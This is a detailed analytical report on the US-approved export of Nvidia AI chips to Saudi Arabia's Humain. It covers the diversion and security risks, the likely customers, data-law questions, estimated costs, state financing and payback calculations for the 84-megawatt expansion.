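Supporters of the exports argue that the Gulf states will build AI data centres anyway and that the United States should want them to use American technology. The Commerce Department said the approvals would "promote continued American AI dominance". Soliman added that American cloud companies could use Gulf data centres to reach customers in Asia and Africa, and that clear rules would encourage developing countries to choose American suppliers over Chinese ones. He believes the country with the most computing power will lead in AI, so the United States should expand its capacity through partners abroad.

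Part of this argument depends on China being able to supply the Gulf instead, and there is some reason to doubt that it could. The US approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). If Chinese companies want that many American chips, China's own chipmakers probably can't spare enough good ones to fill large Saudi orders. That could change within the life of a data centre, but even then, software written for Nvidia's chips would make it harder for Humain to switch.

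Washington also has influence after the sale, because Humain will need software updates and spare parts from American suppliers and US permission to buy the next generation of chips. This influence is strongest while Humain's plans are far from complete. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), Humain would use up its 2025 allowance with well under 100 megawatts of new machines, and it hopes to have 6,600 megawatts by 2034. It would need many more approvals to get there, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could refuse any of them.

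#### Gulf money

Tom's Hardware reported that the UAE committed to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years as part of the agreement that gave it access to Nvidia's chips. Saudi Arabia has also pledged large investments. The Trump administration counts these pledges among the benefits of exporting the chips, along with the money American chipmakers earn from the sales.

Pledges this large are difficult to enforce, and they can include investments the funds would have made anyway. Saudi money is also limited, so what Humain spends on buildings and power in Riyadh is not available for PIF to invest in American data centres. Much of the money spent on the chips, however, goes to American companies.

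#### Diversion and remote access

The main objection is that China could get the chips, or the use of them. Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader in the US Senate, said in May 2025 that no one had explained how Saudi Arabia and the UAE would keep the chips out of Chinese hands. Fortune pointed to agreements on sharing defence technology with China, and noted that Aramco, now Humain's minority owner, had been publicly enthusiastic about models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek.

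Aramco's use of DeepSeek is weak evidence of a risk to the chips, because anyone can download many of DeepSeek's models and run them without giving DeepSeek access to the hardware. The defence ties are stronger evidence, since they involve people and institutions that already exchange sensitive technology with China.

David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time of the 2025 agreements, replied that smuggling would be easy to detect, because modern AI chips sit in huge, heavy racks that an inspector can count. But size alone is not much protection. A GB300 NVL72 rack recently turned up in Shanghai, and its maker, Gigabyte, said it had shipped the rack to Malaysia under licence in late 2025 as a sample. Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) reported that no one had confirmed how the rack reached China. Huang also acknowledged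 chip smuggling to China in testimony to Congress, according to Arab News' *Nvidia chief admits chip smuggling to China* (2026).

Still, Sacks's argument is more convincing for Humain than for a small trading company. Humain is a prominent state company with a few large sites, and it needs future licences far more than it needs the profit from selling a few racks. Large-scale smuggling from its data centres would be easy to notice and would seriously harm the kingdom.

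Remote access was always the more serious risk, because a Chinese company could rent thousands of GPUs without anyone moving a machine. The November rule addresses much of this risk in principle, but it is unclear whether Humain and BIS can identify a Chinese company that rents through a foreign subsidiary or a series of intermediaries.

Washington has approved the sale of 900,000 chips to China, about 26 times Humain's allowance. The four Chinese companies that a congressional committee highlighted are all on a Pentagon list of alleged military-backed companies. Because the January policy lets China buy the H200 and weaker chips directly, it makes little sense to block Humain mainly to keep those chips from China. But the policy doesn't cover the Blackwell and Rubin chips that Humain is buying, so China still has good reason to seek them through other countries.

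#### Computing outside the United States

Some critics worry more about moving important computing abroad than about China. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule reflected this concern and would have limited the share of their AI computing that the largest American cloud companies could place outside the United States and its closest allies. A foreign government can seize the machines, pressure the people who run them or demand favours for keeping them on. Computers in the Gulf are also within range of Iranian missiles.

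The October plan is too small to raise this concern by itself. Its 27,000 GPUs would together have about a fifth of the 8-bit computing power of Stargate Abilene alone. Soliman called 35,000 chips modest, estimating that one gigawatt would need roughly 500,000. But he valued the approval as a precedent for a "massive compute buildout", which is what the critics fear. If Humain built its full 6.6 gigawatts and American customers used most of it, a Saudi decision or an attack could disrupt services that Americans depend on.

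#### Power for an authoritarian state

The exports also strengthen a government that tolerates little dissent. *The Man Who Bought the World*, a 2024 Human Rights Watch report, linked PIF to serious abuses and described how much power the fund gives Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who chairs it. Humain adds a national computing service to the companies under his control. The company's early work for the commerce ministry is ordinary administration, but the same machines could search messages, recognise faces or profile critics.

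Supporters can reply that Saudi Arabia does not need 27,000 new GPUs for surveillance. Much of that work runs on older or cheaper chips, and the government could buy the software elsewhere. American suppliers might also have some say over how the government uses their products. That would require conditions on use, and there is no public sign of any. The standards Soliman proposed dealt with protecting the technology and did not cover what the Saudi state does with it. BIS can consider human rights when it reviews a licence application, but the Commerce Department did not mention them when it approved Humain's chips.

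## Who will use the computers

An unnamed American customer would take 50 of the plan's 84 megawatts, but in October it had not yet signed a final agreement. The other 34 megawatts are probably for Humain Cloud, which already has customers but ran on only 1.1 megawatts at launch.

### Humain Cloud's customers

The cloud's best-documented customer is the Saudi Ministry of Commerce, which uses it for inspections, fraud detection and business registration. Middle East AI News reported that the ministry wants shorter processing times and better compliance with its rules. Humain hasn't said which models do this work. Software for these jobs typically ranks businesses for inspection, flags inconsistent records and reads applicants' documents.

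Work like this needs little computing power. If the ministry ran a million 5,000-token documents a month through a language model, the system would process about 1,900 tokens a second on average. One or two HGX B300 servers could probably handle that, and Humain Cloud started with about 59 of them.

Humain's own Arabic models could use far more computing power. The company hopes to offer Humain Chat to the world's more than 400 million Arabic speakers. In November 2025, Humain said it would train Humain Chat with Nemotron, Nvidia's set of open models and training tools. Training needs many GPUs for weeks at a time, while serving a chatbot needs a steadier supply that grows with the number of users.

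But some of that use will happen on other companies' machines. Humain will offer its Allam models through Amazon's Bedrock service, according to Developing Telecoms' *AWS expands Humain AI Zone plans, Saudi Arabia cloud region on track*, and HUMAIN (2026) announced similar work with Microsoft in August. A customer who runs a model through Bedrock normally uses Amazon's computers, so Allam could become popular without filling Humain's data centres.

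Humain Cloud also hopes to serve banks, hospitals, manufacturers, and energy and telecom companies. Aramco, Humain's minority owner, is an obvious prospect. A partnership with the French model developer Mistral, announced in August (Mistral, 2026), could bring in customers who want a choice of models hosted inside the kingdom.

### What 90 percent utilisation means

Humain said at the cloud's launch that customers were already using more than 90 percent of the cluster. Middle East AI News took this as confirmation that demand exceeds supply. The figure is a good sign for the existing machines, but it is weak evidence of demand for another 34 megawatts.

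The existing cluster has only about 470 GPUs, so one large job could fill it. The Allam version that Humain released in 2025 has 34 billion parameters. Training a model of that size from scratch on 10 trillion tokens would take about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, which would occupy the whole cluster for about 32 days if the GPUs achieved 35 percent of their peak FP8 speed. The 12,000 GPUs in the new 34 megawatts have enough combined speed to do the same work in about 12 hours.

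Humain Cloud would therefore gain about 25 times as many GPUs as it has now, with 62 times the FP8 computing power. To keep 90 percent of the new GPUs in use, it would need customers for 10,800 of them, compared with about 420 today.

"Utilisation" can also mean either that a customer has reserved a GPU or that the GPU is running a job. Humain did not define its figure or say how much of the use came from its own products, which may not earn outside revenue. Signed reservations for 2027, with their length and price, would be much better evidence of demand.

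The cloud will also have more competition by then. Amazon said its first Saudi cloud region, a group of local data centres, was on track to open in December 2026. Saudi customers who need to keep data in the country will be able to use it for many jobs. PIF itself has signed what it describes as a non-binding memorandum with Microsoft and the Saudi technology company SITE to explore a "sovereign" cloud under national data controls. Humain also rents out its AMD systems, so some of its customers may choose those over Nvidia's.

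### The unnamed American customer

The National identified the customer only as a US company, and no later report appears to have named it by early December 2026. Several of Humain's known partners could fit that description. The table compares their deals with the October customer's 50 megawatts of Vera Rubin and June 2027 target.

| Company | Capacity | Timing | Status | Could it be the October customer? |
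|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 500 MW, with a first phase of 50 MW | no confirmed opening date | framework agreement | yes, if it changed its choice of chips |
| Amazon | up to 50 MW; earlier plan for up to 150,000 accelerators | by 2028 | announced plan, contract terms not public | unlikely |
| Together AI | 250 MW | no start date | announced partnership, contract terms not public | yes, if it is taking the capacity in phases |
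| Nebius | up to 50 MW | from late 2027 | preliminary framework agreement | no |
| Reflection AI | not public | not public | no contract terms appear to be public | too little information |

None of these companies has publicly reported running its planned capacity at Humain.

xAI, now part of SpaceX, matches the size but would have had to switch from GB300s to Vera Rubin. It signed a framework agreement with Humain on 19 November 2025, according to Parvathy S, in *HUMAIN & xAI Partner to Develop Data Center in Saudi Arabia*. A framework sets out what two companies intend to do and leaves the binding terms for later contracts.

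Like the October customer, Amazon is American and has a 50-megawatt project, but the other details match poorly. Amazon's project will combine Nvidia systems with its own Trainium chips, whereas the October customer's 50 megawatts are all Vera Rubin. Developing Telecoms gave 2028 as the launch date for Amazon's project, which is too late, though Amazon said "by 2028", which allows an earlier start.

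The Amazon project also shows how much a plan can change before construction. Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (November 2025) described plans for up to 150,000 AI accelerators in Riyadh. The 50 megawatts would give each of 150,000 accelerators 333 watts, about a tenth of what Humain allows for a Rubin GPU, so it must be either a first instalment or a much smaller project.

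Together AI rents computing to developers who use open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Techstrong IT reported that the 250 megawatts planned with Humain would roughly triple Together AI's capacity, and that the company would use Humain's chips. The enlarged data centre MIS is building is also 250 megawatts, and its first 50 megawatts should be ready about three months before the October customer's target. Humain has not linked the projects, and the matching size may be a coincidence, since Humain's next AMD phase and its AirTrunk project are also 250 megawatts.

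Together AI expects the partnership to bring in more than $5 billion of gross annualised revenue in its first year, but its announcement gives no contract price or opening date. IBM (2026) gave more detail about its own agreement with Together AI from the same month. It put the value at $240 million over several years, named the hardware as HGX B300, and gave the first quarter of 2027 as the expected date.

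Nebius can be ruled out on nationality and timing. ServerNews' *Nebius арендует до 50 МВт в дата-центре в городе будущего Неом* (2026) reports that DataVolt described the talks over Oxagon as advanced, so the parties still had terms to settle. By contrast, dpa-AFX's *Nebius Signs 50 MW Deal With AIB Data Centers* (2026) reports that Nebius made a binding agreement for 50 megawatts with another provider in September.

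The customer may be a company not listed in the table. Microsoft is a partner, but its agreement with Humain focuses on models and engineers, and the companies only "plan to explore" infrastructure, according to Sharikat Mubasher's *HUMAIN, Microsoft team up to scale AI in Saudi Arabia* (2026). Luma AI, a Californian developer of video models, announced in November 2025 that Humain was leading its $900 million funding round and that Luma would use a planned Saudi cluster. The public evidence is not strong enough to identify any one company as the customer.

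### What a final agreement would settle

An offtake agreement usually sets the price for several years. Under a "take-or-pay" clause, the customer pays even for capacity it does not use. Regular payments usually begin after the customer has tested the finished system.

The customer's credit matters as much as the length of the contract. Nvidia agreed to lease a 1-gigawatt data centre in Texas from the developer Hut 8 for an initial 15 years and $19.6 billion. Nvidia's credit rating and guarantees helped Hut 8 borrow $4.3 billion at a lower rate, about 6.1 percent, according to InternetUA's *Nvidia орендує дата-центр у Техасі за $50 мільярдів* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. Lenders would have much less confidence in a young company's promise to pay.

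Financially weaker customers can pay part of the price in advance. BTW Media's *QumulusAI signs $124m deals for 1,280 Blackwell GPUs* reported that the American cloud company QumulusAI signed $124 million of contracts covering 1,280 Blackwell GPUs, with $21.9 million, or about 18 percent, committed upfront. An advance payment gives the builder cash for equipment and makes it costly for the customer to leave.

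No such terms are public for Humain's American customer. The condition "subject to final agreements", which EconoTimes relayed from The National's report, could leave open the price, the contract length, the site and even the amount of capacity. The parties may also still have to decide who will buy the GPUs and what happens if the US government refuses or delays an export licence.

If the customer withdraws before signing, Humain will normally bear its own losses. These would be small if it had only made plans, but much larger if it had already ordered the roughly 208 racks needed for 15,000 Rubin GPUs. Humain could try to move the racks to its cloud, but the cloud would then need users for more than twice as many new GPUs. Humain might also need new US permission if the export licence named the original customer as the end user.

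If a customer drops out after signing, Humain's loss depends on the contract and on who owns the chips. If Humain owns them, it must find another user while the chips lose value, though a termination fee or deposit could cover part of the cost. If the customer owns them, the customer bears that loss, and Humain is left with an empty hall with power and cooling, which it could probably rent out again. A guarantee from a large parent company would protect Humain better than a claim against a bankrupt start-up.

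Humain could also fail to deliver the capacity. Customers often negotiate compensation for delays, or the right to cancel if the capacity arrives too late. Humain would therefore want the contract to treat a refused export licence or war damage as an event outside its control.

### Why an American company would rent in Saudi Arabia

Speed is probably the best reason for a US developer to use computers in Saudi Arabia. The developer may have money and chips but no building with enough power, and local opposition makes new US sites harder to find. Gizmodo's *Fleeing Data Center Backlash at Home, American AI Startup Sets Up Shop* cites a March 2026 Gallup poll in which 48 percent of Americans strongly opposed new data centres in their area and 7 percent strongly favoured them. Together AI's chief executive, Vipul Prakash, said cancellations and moratoriums were making American capacity even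 scarcer.

Saudi Arabia can offer land and political support, but Humain's delays weaken the promise of fast delivery. *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (Martin, 2026) reports that DataVolt is trying to shorten construction at Oxagon, where it hopes to sell computing to foreign customers. A customer that needs machines in June 2027 will care more about whether a data hall is finished than about how much the kingdom plans to build.

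Cheap electricity, which features prominently in Saudi marketing, would save customers little compared with the price of renting GPUs. If power cost 3 cents less per kilowatt-hour than at an American site, a customer using 50 megawatts constantly would save about $13 million a year. That is about 10 cents per GPU per hour, while recent Nvidia GPUs generally rent for several dollars an hour. Cheaper land, construction or loans could add to the saving, but Humain has not published a price to compare.

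Saudi investment can be a stronger attraction. Humain plans a global venture fund of at least $10 billion. Amin has said the fund will invest only in companies that commit to using Saudi data centres for part of their computing or to employing people in the kingdom (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*). A start-up could agree to use Saudi data centres partly to get Saudi capital.

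xAI has such a tie. The anonymous website vision2030.pages.dev says Humain invested $3 billion in the company in February 2026 and that the stake later became SpaceX shares. Investments of this kind make a tenant weaker evidence of demand. If Humain gives a company money and the company spends part of it renting Humain's computers, the contract shows less about what an independent customer would pay.

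#### Distance and security

Distance from users is a modest drawback for most AI work. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a signal from San Francisco to Riyadh and back takes at least 130 milliseconds. That delay hardly matters for training, where the GPUs exchange most of their data inside the building, or for a chatbot that takes several seconds to write an answer. It matters more for live speech and for software that makes many short calls to a model in sequence. Frankfurt is much closer, with a minimum round trip of about 43 milliseconds, which supports Together AI's plan to serve Europe from the kingdom.

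The war with Iran is a more serious deterrent. Attacks have hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, according to ServerNews' *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (2026). The Bahrain site was already out of service when it was last hit, in late July. A customer can copy its data and finished models to another country, but it can't quickly replace 15,000 GPUs in the middle of a training run.

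Some customers will also worry about theft. A trained model is a set of files that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, and anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere. Gizmodo cited a Brookings Institution warning that Gulf data centres could speed up the progress of America's rivals, especially China. Encryption makes copying harder, and recent Nvidia GPUs can protect data while they process it. Customers would still depend on Humain to control who enters the building and maintains the machines.

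Working with a Saudi state company can hurt a customer's reputation. In 2019 the American entertainment company Endeavor returned a $400 million Saudi investment after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Many American technology companies have still announced Saudi deals since then. The risk may be greater for a company whose staff or users object to helping the Saudi government.

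### Which country's law covers the data

An American company that puts data on computers in Riyadh brings that data under Saudi law. The kingdom's Personal Data Protection Law applies to personal data that companies process there, including data about people who live elsewhere, and restricts its transfer abroad. A customer that trains models on public web pages or serves foreign users would need to check these rules, because both can involve personal data.

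Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can also require an American provider to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. The company could then face a US order to produce data and a Saudi rule against sending it. If the company rented whole machines and held the encryption keys itself, that would limit what Humain could reveal, but the company would still have its own legal duties.

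Saudi Arabia has proposed "data embassies" to reduce such conflicts. A data embassy stores information in one country under another country's law, much as an embassy gives diplomats legal protection abroad. Estonia has kept copies of important government records in Luxembourg under an arrangement of this kind. In April 2025 the Saudi communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would extend the idea to companies. It proposed three types of site:

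- A private hub would serve a foreign government, under that country's law and an agreement between the two states.
- An extended hub would let an operator serve customers under the foreign country's law, also with an agreement between the states.
- A virtual hub would let a Saudi-based provider host customers' data under the law of a foreign state that the Saudi cabinet had approved.

The virtual hub would probably suit an American tenant best. US courts could decide disputes over its data, and Saudi authorities would help enforce the courts' orders. But the tenant would still rely on the Saudi government to respect the arrangement when Saudi security interests were at stake, and the arrangement would not protect the computers from missile attacks or power cuts.

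The consultation on the draft law closed in May 2025, but neither a final law nor a US-Saudi agreement creating a hub for American companies appears to be public. Unless that changes before June 2027, Humain's customer will have to rely on ordinary Saudi law, its contract and its own encryption.

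## What the plan costs and who pays

Humain has not published a price for the 84-megawatt expansion. Judging by similar data centres, it would cost about $3.2 billion, roughly three-quarters of it for computers and the networks between them. In November 2026 Aramco and a state lender completed deals that give Humain up to $3.3 billion in cash and loans. None of the parties has said publicly that this money is for the expansion, and Humain has several other projects to pay for.

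### Estimating the price

Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Stargate Abilene at $31.2 billion for 824 megawatts, or $37.9 million per megawatt. At that rate, Humain's plan would cost $3.18 billion. The HGX B300 phase would cost about $530 million, the US customer's machines $1.9 billion, and Humain Cloud's Vera Rubin systems $760 million.

Epoch AI's figures for other sites give about the same rate: $38.0 million per megawatt for Meta's data centre in Aiken, $38.1 million for Lake Mariner, which runs Google's chips for Anthropic, and $37.6 million for a Huawei site in China. Such different chips are unlikely to cost the same per megawatt, so Epoch AI probably applies one standard rate everywhere. If so, its figure for one site cannot be used to check its figure for another.

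Two outside figures suggest a range of $1.7 billion to $5.0 billion for Humain's 84 megawatts. In August 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors that a 1-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's products. At that rate, 84 megawatts would cost $4.2 billion to $5.0 billion. The AMD deal that Fortune reported, $10 billion for 500 megawatts, works out to $20 million per megawatt, or $1.7 billion for 84.

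The AMD figure of $20 million per megawatt is probably too low, because the building alone costs nearly half that. Huang's figure may be too high, since Nvidia benefits when investors expect a large market. The true cost is more likely to be above $3.2 billion than below it, because Rubin GPUs do much more computing per megawatt than the Blackwell chips at Abilene, and Nvidia will presumably charge more for them.

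Humain's own projects help show how the total cost breaks down. Its contract with MIS comes to $9.4 million per megawatt ($2.34 billion ÷ 250). MEED's estimate for the Al-Saad data centre is similar, at $10 million per megawatt. Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Riyadh’s Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025) reported an initial investment of about $3 billion with AirTrunk, which belongs to the private equity firm Blackstone and a Canadian pension fund. If that sum pays for all of AirTrunk's planned 250 megawatts, the cost is about $12 million per megawatt.

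The next table uses the MIS figure for the building, bases the cost of grid works on a loan described below, and assigns the rest of Epoch AI's $37.9 million to computing equipment. It allocates 16 percent of that remainder to networking, which was networking's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales in the quarter to October 2025.

| Calculated cost | Per megawatt | For 84 MW |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs and servers | $23.6 million | $1.98 billion |
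| Networking | $4.5 million | $0.38 billion |
| Building, cooling and on-site electrical equipment | $9.4 million | $0.79 billion |
| Grid works | $0.4 million | $0.03 billion |
| Total | $37.9 million | $3.18 billion |

If the US customer buys its own GPUs and rents only space, power and cooling, Humain's share of the cost would fall to about $1.8 billion.

### The loans from Infra

On 8 November, 17 days after the Nvidia announcement, Humain signed two loans with the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), a state lender. CairoScene's *Saudi Arabia's Infra & HUMAIN Sign $667 Million AI Financing Deals* (2026) gives the terms. One loan, of up to 1.1 billion riyals ($293 million), will pay to buy and install GPUs for about 25 megawatts of IT load. The other, of up to 1.4 billion riyals ($373 million), will pay for substations, transmission lines and grid connections that could serve up to 1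 gigawatt of future data centres.

The GPU loan comes to $11.7 million per megawatt, less than a third of the estimated cost of $37.9 million. Part of the difference is that the loan does not pay for a building. The computing equipment alone should cost about $28 million per megawatt, and the loan would cover about 42 percent of that.

Lenders rarely finance the full price of equipment, because they want the borrower to lose money first if the project fails, but 42 percent is still low. Alvarez & Marsal, a consulting firm that Hancock cites, expects Saudi Arabia's AI and cloud expansion to need up to $42 billion by 2030, with debt supplying $32 billion, or 76 percent. Humain may therefore be using more of its own cash or also borrowing from someone else. It could also be buying cheaper chips, since neither party has named the supplier.

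Infra's earlier agreement with Humain also points to partial funding. In January 2026 HUMAIN and Infra (2026) announced a framework of up to $1.2 billion for up to 250 megawatts, or $4.8 million per megawatt. That cannot cover the whole build, because the MIS contract for that much capacity costs almost twice as much, excluding GPUs. Baxtel's *Data Center News* (2026) was therefore wrong to describe the $1.2 billion as the amount Humain needed to build the 250 megawatts.

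AFP's *Saudi's Humain secures $1.2 bn to expand AI, digital infrastructure* (2026) overstated the January agreement in its headline, because the terms were non-binding. The November loans turned about 56 percent of the $1.2 billion into signed agreements. Both amounts are maximums, and Nexithon Technologies notes that the parties have not disclosed the interest rate, the repayment period or how much Humain has borrowed so far.

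#### Whether the GPU loan funds the Nvidia plan

Neither CairoScene nor Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) connects the loan to the October announcement, and the 25 megawatts do not match any of the phases in that announcement. The loan could pay for the 14 megawatts of HGX B300 and part of something else, or it could just as well pay for AMD systems. The timing would fit the HGX B300 servers, because Humain should be paying for them this quarter.

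The loan may be better evidence of demand. According to Nexithon Technologies, Infra's published rules require customers to have contracted for at least half of a project's capacity, or to be in advanced negotiations for it, when the financing closes. If Infra applied the rule here, Humain had customers signed or in advanced negotiations for at least 12.5 of the 25 megawatts. But a lender has a good deal of discretion over what counts as "advanced negotiations", and the state owns both Infra and its borrower.

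The grid loan will do little for the 84-megawatt expansion. The expansion's proportional share of the loan would be about $31 million, and the grid works are meant for later sites.

### The rest of the money

Aramco has put in far more than Infra. On 1 November, Aramco and PIF announced that Aramco had completed its purchase of 49 percent of Humain, in a joint statement quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN* (2026). According to the full statement, reproduced in Abdel Azim's *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (2026), Aramco contributed about 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) in cash during 2026, along with AI, computing and digital assets. Aramco repeated the dollar figure in its third-quarter results two days later, according to Xinhua's *Saudi Aramco's adjusted net income up 9 pct in Q3* (2026).

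The statement says the cash goes to Humain, so the company can spend it on data centres. If Aramco had bought existing shares from PIF, Humain would have received nothing. The price implies that Humain is worth at least $5.3 billion ($2.6 billion ÷ 0.49). Including Aramco's other assets would raise that figure, but the owners did not put a value on them.

Aramco can easily afford its contribution for the whole year, which equals about eight days of free cash flow at the third-quarter rate of $28.2 billion per quarter. For Humain, $2.6 billion would cover little beyond the MIS contract, which alone would use 89 percent of it, although that contract may include buildings for some of the 84 megawatts.

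The joint statement also describes 3 gigawatts by 2030 as Humain's own target, so a mix-up with the national target is unlikely. Humain has probably raised its goal from the 1.9 gigawatts it still gave in September. At $37.9 million per megawatt, 3 gigawatts would cost about $114 billion, 44 times what Aramco is contributing this year. Partners and tenants would have to pay for much of it.

| Source of money | Amount | Status |
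|---|---|---|
| PIF | no total published | founder, keeps 51 percent |
| Aramco | about $2.6 billion in cash in 2026, plus assets | deal completed 1 November 2026 |
| Infra, for GPUs | up to $293 million | signed 8 November 2026 |
| Infra, for grid works | up to $373 million | signed 8 November 2026 |
| Infra, rest of the January framework | up to $533 million (calculated) | non-binding |
| AirTrunk | about $3 billion at first | partnership for other data centres |
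| Data-centre fund | $2.5 billion | sought from investors in September 2026 |
| Share sale | not set | in preparation; aim of 2029 |

PIF paid for most of Humain's early growth but wants to pay for less of its future growth. Kurt Davis Jr, who advises on debt and capital at Alvarez & Marsal, told Hancock that PIF has explicitly asked the companies it owns to rely less on state money. In January, EnterpriseAM had already taken the Infra framework as a sign that the kingdom was moving from memorandums with foreign companies to drawing on its own institutions' capital.

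Most of this money is still public. The Saudi government and PIF own nearly all of Aramco, and Infra's chairman is the economy minister. Their support makes it unlikely that Humain will run out of cash before finishing an 84-megawatt project. It also means that no private investor has yet put a price on the company.

#### A possible share sale

Tareq Amin said in October 2025 that he aimed to list Humain in Riyadh and New York by 2029, though the company has not committed to that date. Even if he meets it, the listing will raise money too late to buy machines that should be running by August 2027.

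A credible plan to list its shares could still help Humain borrow now, because lenders would expect new capital and audited accounts. Davis saw a problem with the timing, because a 2029 listing would present Humain to investors "mid-construction, with most of its capex still ahead of it". They would have to judge the company mainly on its contracts, and a signed agreement with the US customer would be one of the first large ones they could examine.

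The $2.5 billion fund could arrive sooner. Bloomberg reported in early September that Humain was seeking local and foreign investors to finance new data centres through it. Mohammed Soliman told Hancock that bringing in American shareholders might also help Humain win the kind of access to chips that Washington has given G42.

### What the computers could earn

Together AI's forecast of more than $5 billion a year from its 250-megawatt project with Humain is the closest thing to a published income figure. At that rate, income would be more than $20 million a year per megawatt, or more than $1 billion for the US customer's 50 megawatts. Humain plans about 300 Rubin GPUs per megawatt, so each GPU would have to bring in about $7.60 for every hour of the year.

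Humain would not receive all of that. Together AI's figure is gross revenue, which most likely means what developers pay for computing and model use before the two companies divide it. Together AI needs part of the money to cover its software, staff and unsold computing hours. The figure is also annualised, so Together AI may have scaled it up from a shorter period, and first-year receipts could be lower.

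The QumulusAI contracts are a rougher guide to what GPUs alone rent for. They come to about $97,000 per Blackwell GPU, which is $3.70 an hour if the contracts last three years and $5.50 if they last two. A Rubin GPU is faster and should rent for more, at least at first.

#### A simple payback calculation

Suppose Humain pays the full $1.9 billion for the customer's 50 megawatts and owns all 15,000 GPUs. Renting them all out around the clock at $1 per GPU-hour would bring in $131 million a year. The next table includes an assumed $100 million a year for electricity, staff, repairs and insurance, but excludes interest and tax. Utilisation is the share of GPU-hours that somebody pays for.

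| Price per GPU-hour | Payback at 60% utilisation | Payback at 90% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | 13.9 years | 7.4 years |
| $4.00 | 8.8 years | 5.1 years |
| $5.00 | 6.4 years | 3.9 years |
| $6.00 | 5.1 years | 3.1 years |
| $7.60 | 3.8 years | 2.4 years |

At 90 percent, the level Middle East AI News reported for Humain Cloud's first small cluster, the investment pays back within about five years at any price of $4 or more. At 60 percent, Humain would need to charge about $6 to recover its investment in the same time. A take-or-pay contract would remove most of this risk.

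The result also depends on how long the chips remain worth renting. Large cloud companies generally spread the cost of servers over five or six years, while sceptics think the newest AI chips bring in good money for only about three. If Humain has to recover the cost of the computing equipment in three years and the cost of the building and grid works in 20, it would need to charge about $5.00 an hour at 90 percent utilisation, or $7.50 at 60 percent. If it can recover the equipment cost over six years instead, those prices drop to $3.00 and $4.60.

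At 6 percent interest, on a debt that averages half the original cost, Humain would pay about $57 million a year. That adds roughly 50 cents per GPU-hour to the required price at 90 percent utilisation.

The table holds prices constant, which is probably too optimistic. If Humain started at $6.00 with 90 percent utilisation and the price fell by a fifth each year, payback would take five years instead of three. A long contract at a fixed price is therefore worth more to Humain than a high price for the first year.

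Humain could avoid most of this uncertainty by letting the customer buy the GPUs. Nvidia leases the Texas data centre from Hut 8 for $1.3 million per megawatt a year. At that rent, 50 megawatts would bring in $65 million a year. The building and grid works would cost about $490 million, which would take more than seven years to recover, excluding running costs, but a building can earn rent for decades.

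### Whether the spending makes sense

Humain's state backing could hide a bad investment. A private company with half-empty data centres would soon have trouble borrowing, but Humain could turn to PIF, Aramco or Infra, which might all accept a low return for political reasons. Nexithon Technologies says lenders are relying more on Humain's shareholders than on its customer contracts.

Some of Humain's revenue may also come from the company itself and businesses connected to it. Humain has not disclosed what it charges itself to run its Arabic models, and Aramco plans to become a large user as well as an owner. Humain's venture fund, which Soliman described as "industrial policy in a venture wrapper", could also bring in tenants. A full data centre would therefore not prove that the business is profitable.

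Nvidia takes much less risk. By the estimate above, computing equipment accounts for about $2.4 billion of the plan, and Nvidia would receive a large part of that whether or not Humain found tenants. If Humain failed, Nvidia would lose later orders but keep the money for chips it had delivered. AMD and Cisco are somewhat more exposed in Saudi Arabia because they are investing in their joint venture with Humain. Nvidia's support for the October plan is good evidence that it expects to sell chips, but little evidence of what Humain will earn from them.

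Supporters judge the plan by its effect on the whole Saudi economy, which depends heavily on oil. AFP described Humain as part of a bet that AI can help the kingdom diversify. Local computing could help Saudi companies develop software. Aramco says its technology has produced $11.3 billion of value since 2023, a significant part of it from AI. That is the company's own measure, but even a modest improvement in an oil business of its size could be worth more than the rent from 50 megawatts.

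Buying 84 megawatts of foreign hardware is a fairly weak way to diversify the economy. About three-quarters of the money would go on equipment that Saudi Arabia does not make, and a finished data centre employs few people for its cost. The kingdom would gain more from any companies and skills that develop around the machines, but those gains will take years to judge. The money also comes partly from oil, so a long fall in Aramco's profits could leave Humain short of capital just when the country most needs other income.

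Alvarez & Marsal argues for expansion because Saudi Arabia has 12 watts of data-centre capacity per person, compared with around 50 in the United States and the UAE. That leaves plenty of room for growth, but it does not prove that there will be enough paying customers to fill the new capacity. The firm also advises companies on raising money, so it has an interest in more projects going ahead.

Humain could best answer its critics with signed contracts, but it has few to show. Nexithon Technologies called the preliminary Nebius deal the first real sign of demand. The US customer's 50 megawatts could be a sound investment even by a private lender's standards if the customer has good credit and commits to paying about $5 per GPU-hour for at least four years. Humain Cloud's 34 megawatts are harder to justify on income alone, because Saudi ministries and state companies will probably account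 for much of the use, and outsiders cannot yet see what those customers pay.
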